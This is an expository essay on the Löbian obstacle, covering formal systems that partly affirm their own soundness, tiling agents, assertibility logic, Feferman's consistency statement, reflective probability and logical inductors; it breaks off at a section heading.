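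Parity between people and programs does not show how to write a program with a mathematician's ability. An exact simulation of a mathematician's brain would have that ability, but its designers might understand it no better than before. The argument also leaves open whether people have a way around Löb's theorem. They may rely on conclusions whose soundness they cannot prove. A program could do the same, with the same risk of being wrong.

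## Which formal systems can affirm their own soundness, and what do they give up?

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how a program that acts only on proofs could trust conclusions it has not yet reached. Logicians had already found several systems that prove something close to their own consistency. Löb's theorem does not apply to these systems because each lacks something the theorem's proof needs, such as a derivability condition or ordinary multiplication.

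### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat. In the simplest case, a parent program takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe. The parent then considers building a successor with the same axioms and rule.

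The parent can prove that the successor will act only if PA proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the parent must also conclude that the action will be safe, but Löb's theorem rules out the general step from "PA proves φ" (□φ) to φ. The parent could avoid this step by working out every action of the successor beforehand, but then it would have little need for a successor, so it has to approve proofs it has not seen.

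The parent can approve a successor with a weaker system. For example, PA with one round of reflection proves that PA is sound. But a program with ten rounds can build only a successor with nine, so its descendants run out after ten generations. Starting at an infinite ordinal does not prevent this, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. The descendants also lose theorems, such as Goodstein's theorem, which a program with one round of uniform reflection can prove but its successor in PA cannot. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page calls the inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle.

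### The endless chain of thesis advisors

Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the problem in 2013, told a parable in which the refusal looks sensible. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. When someone asks for the proof, she says she learned the theorem from her thesis advisor, after making sure that her advisor reasons exactly as she does. Her advisor learned it from an earlier advisor after the same check. The chain goes back forever, in a world whose past has no beginning, and nobody in it has ever proved the theorem.

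The example assumes an infinite past, but the problem also arises in our world. PA and ZFC can describe infinite chains of this kind, so if either system accepted theorems on such grounds, it would prove falsehoods.

A single formula can produce the same fault with no chain of people at all. Suppose that a program may take an action x whenever it proves ψ(x), where

ψ(x) ↔ (x is safe, or □ψ(x))

PA proves □ψ(x) → ψ(x), since this is part of the definition of ψ. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves ψ(x) for every action x, however dangerous, without needing a proof that x is safe. Henkin's sentence is likewise provable merely because it is equivalent to its own provability.

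The chain stops if each link must have a number. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a program that may act if PA proves that the action is safe, or proves that PA proves this, or proves that PA proves that PA proves it, and so on to any definite depth. Suppose the program reads a useful lemma displayed by a theorem prover that also uses PA. If the prover proved the lemma itself, the program can prove that PA proves the lemma, and therefore that PA proves the action is safe, so it may act.

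Now suppose the prover got the lemma from another prover's screen, which showed it with a depth of 1,584. The first prover may display it with a depth of 1,585 or more. Anyone who follows the screens back finds a smaller number at each step and reaches a prover with an actual proof after at most 1,585 steps. If a screen shows the lemma without a number, the program can derive only that *some* depth exists, and the rule does not let it act.

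This rule adds no axioms to PA, and it is safe if PA is sound. The program's designers believed that PA is sound when they wrote the rule, but the program does not prove it.

### Endless chains that are consistent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a chain of programs to continue forever without falling below a fixed strength. One uses a sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each containing PA. If each system had the axiom that the next one is sound, T₀ could prove that each of its own proofs has a counterpart in T₁. It could then prove its own soundness, which would make it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore gave Tₙ the conditional axiom that *if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC*, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

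A calculation shows for each particular n that the condition holds, so every system can affirm the soundness of the next. T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, which blocks the argument that made the simpler chain inconsistent. But T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition always held, and so it proves that ZFC is inconsistent. The chain is therefore a consistent version of the advisors in the parable, but every program in it accepts a false statement, the same axiom that made Bruno's system unsound.

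The other construction uses one system with an extra symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Its new axiom is that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the system proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. A successor that proves an action safe for κ steps gives its parent grounds to believe that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, so the system need not contain any falsehood. But the program never learns what κ is, or even that it is positive, and it is unclear what the program would mean by κ.

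### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own proposal starts from two cases that counting does not cover. In the first, a program may prove that, for every number n, PA proves φ(n), but not be able to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. The consistency of PA is the standard example. In the second, the program may prove "φ, or PA proves φ". Either half seems to justify acting on φ, but the program may have no proof of either half.

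Deleting "PA proves that" wherever it occurs does not work. For example, the true statement "PA proves that if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1" would become "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

Weaver adds a predicate for assertibility, written here as Jφ, which means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. Its axioms include these:

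- J(φ and ψ) is equivalent to Jφ and Jψ, and J(φ or ψ) is equivalent to Jφ or Jψ.
- "Every n satisfies φ" is assertible exactly when φ(n) is assertible for every n.
- If φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ.
- φ → Jφ, for every φ.

The last axiom, capture (φ → Jφ), rests on the idea that a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of φ also has grounds for calling φ assertible. Weaver omits the converse, Jφ → φ, because adopting it would mean trusting all proofs at once, including proofs that rely on it. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for statements that contain J, so one may not assume "φ is assertible or φ is not assertible".

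The system has to omit both Jφ → φ and excluded middle. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬JL. If L holds, so does ¬JL, but capture gives JL, so the system proves ¬L. With Jφ → φ, it could then infer ¬JL from ¬L, which is a contradiction because ¬JL is equivalent to L. With excluded middle, it could prove J(0 = 1), because JL and ¬JL each make 0 = 1 assertible.

A final axiom makes all the others assertible. The system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, by going through the lines of an arbitrary proof. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like PA, it can show that for each n there is a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by the second axiom so is the general statement that no n codes such a proof.

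Weaver combines this with an action rule, under which Jφ licenses any action that φ licenses. A program that proves □φ, where □ now refers to the new system, can therefore infer Jφ and act. If it proves "φ or □φ", it can also infer Jφ, because φ gives Jφ by capture and □φ gives it as before. The system never infers φ from Jφ. The action rule lets the program act on Jφ as it would on φ, so the programmer has in effect supplied the missing step outside the logic.

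How safe the rule is depends on the starting system. Weaver proves that if the starting system is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if one starts from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged system is consistent but proves J(0 = 1). Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every statement is then assertible and the action rule permits anything. The enlarged system also cannot rule this out by proving ¬J(0 = 1), since it could then infer ¬JL, and the contradiction about L would return.

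The action rule lets a program use an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts independently needs approval for all its future decisions at once, which Weaver regards as much harder. His solution uses an endless sequence of symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each standing for a number one larger than the next. The first program has to prove that J applied κ₁ times to "the goal is achieved" follows from its action, the second has to prove the same for κ₂, and so on. Natural numbers cannot descend forever, so the axioms are consistent only because any single proof uses finitely many of them. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem in this form has a standard solution.

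### A list of axioms that corrects itself

Frege gave up Law V when it led to a contradiction, and mathematicians would presumably give up an axiom of PA for the same reason. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* recounts that the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected somebody might one day find an inconsistency in PA. A mathematician willing to give up axioms this way might reason, "I would drop any axiom that led to a contradiction, so the axioms I keep are consistent."

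Feferman turned this thought into a theorem of PA in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960). With the axioms of PA listed in a fixed order, the nth axiom is *permitted* if no contradiction follows from the first n axioms. All the axioms are permitted if PA is consistent, but if the first contradiction needed axiom 1,000, only the first 999 would be permitted. Feferman's *My route to arithmetization* describes the permitted axioms as the longest consistent initial segment of PA.

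PA proves as follows that no contradiction follows from permitted axioms:

1. Suppose that 0 = 1 follows from some permitted axioms.
2. The proof uses only finitely many axioms. Let the nth axiom on the list be the last of them.
3. This axiom is permitted, so the first n axioms are consistent.
4. But the proof derives 0 = 1 from axioms among the first n, which contradicts step 3.

The argument would work for any list of axioms, so it does not show that the list is a good one. If Frege had put Law V at the end of his list, he could have proved in the same way that his permitted axioms were consistent, but Law V would not have been one of them.

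For PA, however, the permitted axioms are the usual ones if PA is consistent. PA can prove this for each axiom separately, because it proves the consistency of each finite part of itself, as Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952. It does not prove that *all* its axioms are permitted, because its consistency in the ordinary sense would then follow.

This avoids Gödel's second theorem because one of the three derivability conditions fails. Write □*φ for "φ follows from permitted axioms". The first condition, D1, holds because a proof in PA uses finitely many axioms and PA can prove that each is permitted. D2 holds because joining two proofs from permitted axioms gives another such proof. But D3, the condition that □*φ → □*□*φ, must fail, because PA proves ¬□*⊥ and could not do so consistently if all three conditions held. Checking a proof in PA takes a finite calculation, whereas "the first n axioms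 are consistent" is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. If PA were inconsistent, the permitted axioms would be a finite consistent part of PA. This part could not prove its own consistency, so it could not always prove that the axioms in a proof were permitted.

This design most resembles a mathematician who would withdraw an axiom, but it chooses the axiom differently. Frege blamed the law he found least evident, whereas Feferman's definition removes whichever axiom completes the contradiction, and which axiom that is depends on the order of the list. It also removes every later axiom, including those that had nothing to do with the contradiction. No machine can follow the definition directly, because a machine can remove an axiom when it finds a contradiction but can never finish checking that none will appear.

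### Consistency without soundness

Feferman's statement is about consistency, and the knower paradox shows that it cannot be extended to soundness. The paradox arises for any predicate P that satisfies D1, even without D2 or D3, if the system also proves P(φ) → φ for every φ.

Feferman's □* satisfies D1, so PA does not prove that whatever follows from permitted axioms is true. A system that reasons in ordinary logic can therefore have the whole reflection schema for itself only if it lacks D1 or, like Carlson's machine, lacks the self-referential sentence.

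It is also doubtful whether Feferman's statement expresses consistency. The blog post *strikingly simple consistency statement* (2009) describes a cruder definition, due to Mostowski, that illustrates the worry. It counts a proof only if it is not a proof of 0 = 1, so PA trivially proves that no proof that counts ends in 0 = 1. If PA were inconsistent, its proofs of φ and of ¬φ would still count, so D2 fails. Feferman's definition is better because it removes an axiom that causes the contradiction and leaves the rules of inference unchanged.

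Feferman recalls that the logician Georg Kreisel disparaged non-natural consistency statements for years and demanded an account of "canonical" ways to present a system's axioms. Feferman found this galling but granted that Kreisel had a point, and he later worked out such an account. He had originally offered his own statement as a warning that Gödel's second theorem depends on how one describes the axioms as well as on which axioms they are. He proved that when the description has the form of a procedure for listing the axioms, the system does not prove the resulting consistency statement.

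*Goedel's Second Revisited*, a post on a logic mailing list, suggests that a genuine consistency statement should be strong enough on its own to interpret the whole system. This means that the system's language can be translated so that all its theorems become provable from the statement. According to the post, no consistent extension of PA is interpretable in any arithmetical statement that it proves. Feferman's statement therefore fails the test, as would any other that PA proves.

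Henk, in *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*, identifies more exactly what is missing. Using Feferman's statement, PA can define a structure that satisfies its axioms and a formula that behaves like truth in that structure. PA then proves separately that each axiom is true there, but it does not prove the general statement that all its axioms are true there. It would need that general statement to conclude that all its theorems are true in the structure.

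### Systems that revise their theorems

Other logicians treated Feferman's description as a system in its own right. In *Peano's Smart Children*, Visser (1989) studied systems that have the same theorems as PA but come with a self-correction procedure and prove their own consistency. *A smart child of Peano's* (1995) concerns a version that adds induction in stages, starting with simple properties. A sentence counts as provable in this version if it is a theorem of some consistent stage.

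If PA is consistent, it and such a "child" have the same theorems, but PA cannot prove that they do. PA can prove that the child, its self-correcting version, is consistent, so if it could also prove that the two agree, it could prove its own consistency. PA also cannot prove that nothing will need correcting.

In the 1970s Robert Jeroslow's experimental logics and Roberto Magari's dialectical systems took revision further. These systems can assert a statement and later withdraw it, and their theorems are the statements they eventually keep. Such a system need not satisfy D1. It may keep φ for ever without keeping "I keep φ", since no finite calculation shows that it will never withdraw φ. These systems are closer to the history of mathematics than PA is. But a user can never tell which current assertions are permanent, so a program that acts only on statements it knows to be permanent could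 never act.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard weakens the arithmetic instead. His systems use subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. Such a system can express that 3 × 5 = 15 by stating that 15 divided by 5 is 3, but its axioms do not imply that every pair of numbers has a product.

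This matters because Gödel's construction uses operations on codes, such as putting a numeral into a formula, that produce much larger codes. A system that cannot prove that multiplication always has a result cannot prove that these larger codes exist, so it cannot carry out the diagonal argument inside itself.

Willard found that a system can verify its own consistency for certain restricted forms of proof, such as those without intermediate lemmas, if it does not prove that every two numbers have a product. If it also does not prove that every two numbers have a sum, it can verify its consistency for ordinary proofs. None of these systems can prove the canonical reflection principle for itself, so they too can affirm their consistency but not their soundness.

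Almost all mathematicians accept that any two numbers have a sum and a product, so a system that does not guarantee sums is a poor model of their reasoning. Zeilberger, who denies that every integer has a successor, might be content with one. It may also be unclear what such a system's theorems about itself mean. In *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics*, Franks (2005) notes that results such as Gödel's second theorem are provable for weak arithmetics only in non-standard ways, and argues that some recent attempts to give these results a proper meaning using stronger theories fail. This problem is similar to the one Kreisel raised about Feferman's statement.

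### Logics of belief

Philosophers and computer scientists often model reasoners with an operator B for belief or K for knowledge instead of arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the most popular of these logics become subject to Löb's theorem once they allow self-referential sentences. The standard logic of belief includes counterparts of the derivability conditions, such as positive introspection, Bφ → BBφ, which means that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. The logic also has the axiom that nobody believes a contradiction. Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that every reasoner believes a contradiction, much as in Chalmers's argument against Penrose. The standard logics of knowledge fail in the same way.

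Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up positive introspection. In his first logic, a person who believes φ does not believe that they fail to know φ. In his second, weaker logic, a person who believes φ does not *know* that they fail to know it. In both, knowledge still implies truth and beliefs are still consistent. Losing positive introspection seems minor, since people plainly have beliefs they have never noticed.

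But the remedy does not protect knowledge from the knower paradox, which does not use positive introspection. The paradox needs only the axiom Kφ → φ, the rule that every theorem is known, and a sentence G equivalent to ¬KG. Both logics keep the axiom and the rule, so they are inconsistent if they allow such a sentence. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for people must allow self-referential sentences, but the ordinary models he uses to show that Löb's theorem is not derivable in his logics contain none.

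The belief operator avoids the paradox because the logics do not assume that beliefs are true. A logic of knowledge does not have to give up introspection, since Carlson's machine keeps it and is still consistent.

### Does PA prove its consistency after all?

Sergei Artemov thinks that Gödel's theorem has less to do with consistency than most people suppose. In *Provability of Consistency*, a post on a logic mailing list, he starts from Hilbert's informal idea that no finite sequence of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. One can formalise this as a single sentence that quantifies over all numbers, ¬□⊥, which PA does not prove. Or one can formalise it as a scheme, an unlimited list of sentences:

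¬Prf(0, ⊥), ¬Prf(1, ⊥), ¬Prf(2, ⊥), …

Mathematicians regard the two as equivalent, since both are about the ordinary natural numbers. But Artemov points out that they behave very differently in PA, and that PA proves the scheme.

Everyone agrees that PA proves every sentence on the list, but not that this amounts to proving consistency. One objection is that an inconsistent system also proves every sentence on its own list, so the proofs reassure only someone who already trusts the system. Artemov's version may still be closer to what Hilbert was looking for, since Hilbert wanted a method for showing that any given proof does not end in a contradiction.

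Artemov's approach does not help with the Löbian obstacle. Weaver began from this same situation, in which a program proves that each case has a proof but cannot act on the general statement. Artemov calls the proof of the cases a proof of consistency, but the name does not let the program do anything more.

### Soundness as an unstated belief

Every design so far changes what a system proves or how it describes its own proofs. One might object that a reasoner never proves that its logic fits the world, but assumes it whenever it applies a conclusion, just as a chess program follows its rules without containing a statement that they are the right ones. On this view, soundness is a belief outside the logic, about the relation between symbols and what they stand for. A parent program that held this belief would rely on a successor's proofs for the same reason it relied on its own.

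This is plausible as a description of mathematicians. Most have never written down a reflection schema, and in Turing's account of intuition, too, the judgement that the rules are valid lies outside the rules. But a program's designer has to decide what effect the belief has.

Demski pressed this objection in a long exchange with a defender of the proposal. If the belief is an axiom, the program reasons in a stronger system L′, which can affirm the soundness of the old system L but not of L′ itself. If the belief is not an axiom and the program's reasoning stays the same, the program behaves as before and still does not approve its successor. Demski was willing to grant that the program held the belief, but asked how the program used it.

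The defender answered that both programs could reason in L′ and accept from each other only proofs in L. Demski replied that a successor restricted to L is weaker than its parent, and that Löb's theorem never ruled out trusting a weaker successor. If the parent also acts only on proofs in L, the original problem returns. The defender thought the parent needed only to trust what the successor proved, and that ensuring the successor acted accordingly was a separate problem. Demski wanted the parent to be able to let the successor act, so he thought this left out the main part of the problem. He later conceded that he had been stubborn about a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

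Demski's objection shows that the proposal does not solve the original problem, but part of it is still usable. A designer can write a rule that lets a program act on any L-proof from a prover it has checked, which gives the belief a definite effect. This resembles Weaver's action rule, and it likewise covers an assistant that finds proofs but not an independent successor. The rule is only as reliable as the designer's judgement that L is sound.

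One could also avoid the need for such approval. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, Demski's post about research on tiling agents, asked how much the obstacle matters. The reader preferred to study systems whose top-level learning algorithm stays fixed while what it produces grows more capable. In that case, people again do the approving. One could also replace proof with degrees of belief, which changes the problem more deeply.

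| Design | What it affirms of itself | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ever weaker successors | The next system is sound | Theorems in each generation, and in the end any successor |
| Guarded endless chain | The next system, equally strong, is sound | Truth, since every system proves that ZFC is inconsistent |
| Counting rule | Nothing new, but the program acts on proofs at a stated depth | Results that arrive without a number |
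| Assertibility (Weaver) | All its theorems are assertible | The step from assertible to true, and excluded middle for assertibility |
| Self-correcting axioms (Feferman, Visser) | Its permitted axioms are consistent | D3, and a proof that all its axioms are permitted |
| Trial-and-error systems | No general guarantee | Any point at which a theorem is final |
| Weak arithmetics (Willard) | It is consistent, for some or all forms of proof | A guarantee that products, and in some cases sums, exist |
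| Logics of belief (Ahrenbach) | Its beliefs are consistent | Positive introspection, and self-reference about knowledge |
| Carlson's machine | Whatever it knows is true | Self-referential sentences about knowledge, and knowing which program it is |
| Consistency as a scheme (Artemov) | No given number codes a contradiction | The general statement |
| Soundness outside the logic | Nothing that it can state | Approval of a successor that acts on its own |

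## Can degrees of belief take the place of proof?

A program that acts only on proofs cannot act on a statement it has neither proved nor refuted. Mathematicians often face such statements, and they continue working by believing them to different degrees. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, describes them as extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and slightly less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes. A program with graded beliefs might be able to trust itself to a high degree without proving that it is sound. Löb's theorem is about proof, so it does not obviously rule this out.

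### Why people believe unproved statements

Judging what is likely to be true is part of doing mathematics. Someone who wants to derive Q from P often looks for an intermediate statement R that follows from P and implies Q. There may be several candidates, and working on a false one can waste a lot of time.

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some patterns in number theory, such as the one Littlewood studied, fail only for very large numbers. Gowers thinks the success of a random model of the primes leaves virtually no room for doubt that the conjecture is true. In many ways, the primes behave as if each number n had been picked at random with probability 1/ln n (where ln is the natural logarithm), with adjustments for small divisors. The model predicts how many ways there are to write a given even number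 as a sum of two primes, including about twice as many for multiples of 3 as for other even numbers. The actual counts agree remarkably well. The model's predictions are more general and more precise than Goldbach's conjecture, so they had many more chances to fail.

Mathematicians also believe that π is normal, which means that every sequence of digits occurs in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. Nobody has even ruled out that the digits are eventually all 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits known when he wrote show no bias.

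He also gives a cautionary example. The number e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would have taken it for a whole number. That pattern continues for a long time and then stops, whereas a pattern in π would have to *start* after trillions of digits without one, which is much harder to imagine.

Since π either is normal or isn't, it is unclear what it means to say that π is "probably" normal. Gowers thinks the word refers to whether there is a reason for the statement to be true. He connects reasons to truth through the "no-miracle" principle that no surprising mathematical statement is true by accident. The principle applies only to natural statements, and he suggests criteria for naturalness, such as how far one can formulate a statement without particular constants. People still have to judge whether a statement is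 natural enough, so the account relies on some intuitions to explain others.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that falls short of proof and is open to revision. Estimating how many pairs of primes below one million differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, is a good test of such an argument because a computer can count the pairs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses these pairs, called twin primes, as its main example.

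A number near 1,000,000 is prime with probability roughly 1/ln(1,000,000), or 1 in 13.8. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives 1 in 191, or about 5,239 pairs below 1,000,000. Christiano and his co-authors call this step the presumption of independence.

The estimate needs two corrections. Smaller numbers are prime more often, so it is better to add up 1/(ln x)² for each x. Also, whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime are not independent, because divisibility of x by a small prime affects divisibility of x + 2. Both numbers are odd in half of all pairs, whereas independence would give only a quarter, so the estimate doubles. Neither number is a multiple of 3 in one third of all pairs, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. The factor for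 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and those for larger primes are even closer to 1.

| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Independence, with the same chance for every number | 5,239 |
| A separate chance for each number | 6,247 |
| Also divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| Also divisibility by 3 | 9,370 |
| Also divisibility by 5 | 8,785 |
| Also divisibility by 7 | 8,541 |
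| Also divisibility by all larger primes | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the actual count. The same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

The presumption of independence can also fail completely. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, it again gives 5,239 below one million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance. Their method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be surprising. The other is that someone may notice a connection that changes the estimate. The calculated probability covers only chance, so even a probability of 1 may need revising.

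Christiano and colleagues sampled at random from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since without a formal definition of a heuristic argument it is hard to tell how often similar arguments would support false conclusions.

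### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Ordinary probability theory does not describe degrees of belief in unproved mathematical claims well, because it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out everything their beliefs imply. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, as it implies every mathematical truth. Anyone who followed the rule perfectly would then have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even before calculating the digit.

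The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a first result about this finished state, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. By Tarski's theorem, a language such as that of PA cannot contain its own truth predicate. But the four proved that it can contain a symbol for the probabilities assigned to its own sentences, and that these probabilities can be almost exactly right about themselves.

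Let P(φ) be the probability that the assignment gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the expression for this probability inside the language. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

So if φ has probability 0.7, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.7.

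It matters that the intervals are open (they exclude their endpoints). Take a sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 1/2.

- If P(G) were below 1/2, the assignment would be certain that P('G') < 1/2. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 1/2, the assignment would be certain that P('G') > 1/2. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2.

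If the principle also covered exact values, the assignment would have to give probability 1 to the statement that P('G') = 1/2. That would imply that G is false, so G would have probability 0 rather than 1/2, and no assignment could satisfy the principle. With open intervals, the assignment has to give probability 1 only to P('G') being extremely close to 1/2, and it can give a probability between 0 and 1 to P('G') being slightly below 1/2.

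Löb's theorem does not apply to "has probability 1" because the first derivability condition, D1, fails. Let A be equivalent to P('A') < 1. If P(A) were below 1, the assignment would give A probability 1, a contradiction, so P(A) = 1. The assignment therefore also gives probability 1 to the statement that P('A') is less than 1. That statement is false, though the error is smaller than any ordinary fraction.

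This example also shows that a sentence with probability 1 can be false. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) discusses extending a system with the principle that everything the system proves has probability 1. This principle resembles a reflection principle but is weaker, because it does not assert that the theorems are true.

The announcement claims that very little is lost by giving some sentences intermediate probabilities. But no program can calculate such an assignment. If one could, we could go through all sentences in order and keep each sentence or its negation, whichever the program first showed to have a positive probability together with those already kept. The result would be a consistent extension of PA that a machine could recognise and that settled every question of arithmetic, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. *A limit-computable, self-reflective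 distribution* takes up a version closer to a program, in which the assignment has a defining formula and is right about the probabilities this formula gives. "Limit-computable" means that a trial-and-error program, of the kind Putnam and Gold studied, eventually settles on the right values.

The other loss matters more for self-trust. The principle above is a fact about the assignment, stated from outside. We would also like the assignment to give high probability to the principle holding in general. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it cannot give any positive probability to the joint claim that the principle holds in general and that its probabilities obey the usual rules.

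A small change to the argument about G shows why. Let H be equivalent to P('H') < 0.99. As before, P(H) must be 0.99. But if the principle and the usual rules hold in general, the same argument inside the language shows that P('H') is exactly 0.99, so H is false. The assignment gives only a 1% probability to H being false, so it can give at most 1% to the principle and the rules together. A threshold of 0.999 lowers this limit to 0.1%, and since the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1, the probability must be zero.

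This limits what a program could do with the result, because the program would need the principle as a general premise to approve a successor that uses similar probabilities.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues study reasoners that have not finished thinking. They describe a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner considers φ 75% likely that day. Meanwhile, a slow process releases theorems. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem with a proof in PA of at most n characters.

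The traders in this market are programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. A trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. After each day, the possible values of its holdings are those logically compatible with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

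This condition alone makes prices become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a long-running program outputs 0 on every input, and PA proves this separately for each input. If the price of "the output on input n is 0" kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could keep buying these shares and collect $1 for each when its proof appeared. The prices must therefore approach $1, even for outputs that nobody has had time to compute. When there is no pattern to exploit, prices approach the frequency with which such claims are true. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

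Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that meets the condition. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits their budgets, and looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a small change in price can change the traders' orders only slightly. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", no price would balance the market if traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other. Because they have to change their orders gradually, they neither buy nor sell at some price near 50 cents. For a series of such sentences with a threshold of 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents.

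A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs, in roughly this sense:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

If the inductor supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it already considers φ at least about 95% likely on that supposition. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" with one that takes effect gradually around p, because the claim would be false with a sharp condition. For example, let φ state that the inductor will later give φ a probability below 0.5. On the supposition that this probability will be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0.

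This is the closest match so far to a mathematician's trust in their future work, and it comes from a program. But the guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone set every price on day 23 to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, because the program uses resources inefficiently and the bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve are poor.

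### How confident should one be that PA is consistent?

On day n, a logical inductor based on PA assigns a probability to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. The same holds for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, even though ZFC is stronger than PA. A program that assumed consistency until it saw a contradiction could do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent systems that a program can list efficiently, even if their contradictions are far too long for the inductor to have found.

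By contrast, if PA is consistent, the probability of the general statement that PA is consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1. In the proof, a trader with $1 buys shares in "PA is inconsistent". It spends 50 cents on a share once the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once the price is below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1. PA never proves that it is consistent, so no theorem would show that these shares are worthless. The trader would therefore count as exploiting the market, so the price cannot fall to zero.

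Most mathematicians are certain that PA is consistent, so they would call the shares worthless anyway. The market cannot reflect this judgement, because it values shares only by the possibilities that the released theorems have not ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that deduction never provides evidence against non-standard numbers, one of which could satisfy the formula for a proof of 0 = 1.

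The logical inductor assigns a low probability to anybody finding a contradiction in PA in a proof of any length they can specify, but it keeps the probability that PA is inconsistent above zero. This remaining doubt differs from that of people who question PA, such as Voevodsky, who suspected that somebody might find a contradiction.

Conditioning on PA's consistency removes the doubt and gives a logical inductor for PA with its consistency as an added axiom. But conditioning on PA's inconsistency also gives a logical inductor. Bruno, who accepts PA and the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, could use one too. If ZFC is consistent, the probability his inductor assigns to a contradiction in ZFC would still approach 1, while the probability it assigns to one in proofs of up to f(n) symbols would approach 0, whichever f he chose. Using a logical inductor therefore gives no reason to prefer Ada's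 axioms to his.

Nor can one require every truth of arithmetic to have probability 1. The sentences with probability 1 would then be exactly the truths of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly those sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument to show that no such assignment of probabilities is definable in arithmetic. A logical inductor's final probabilities are definable in arithmetic, so they must be below 1 for some truths.

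### Weighing heuristic arguments

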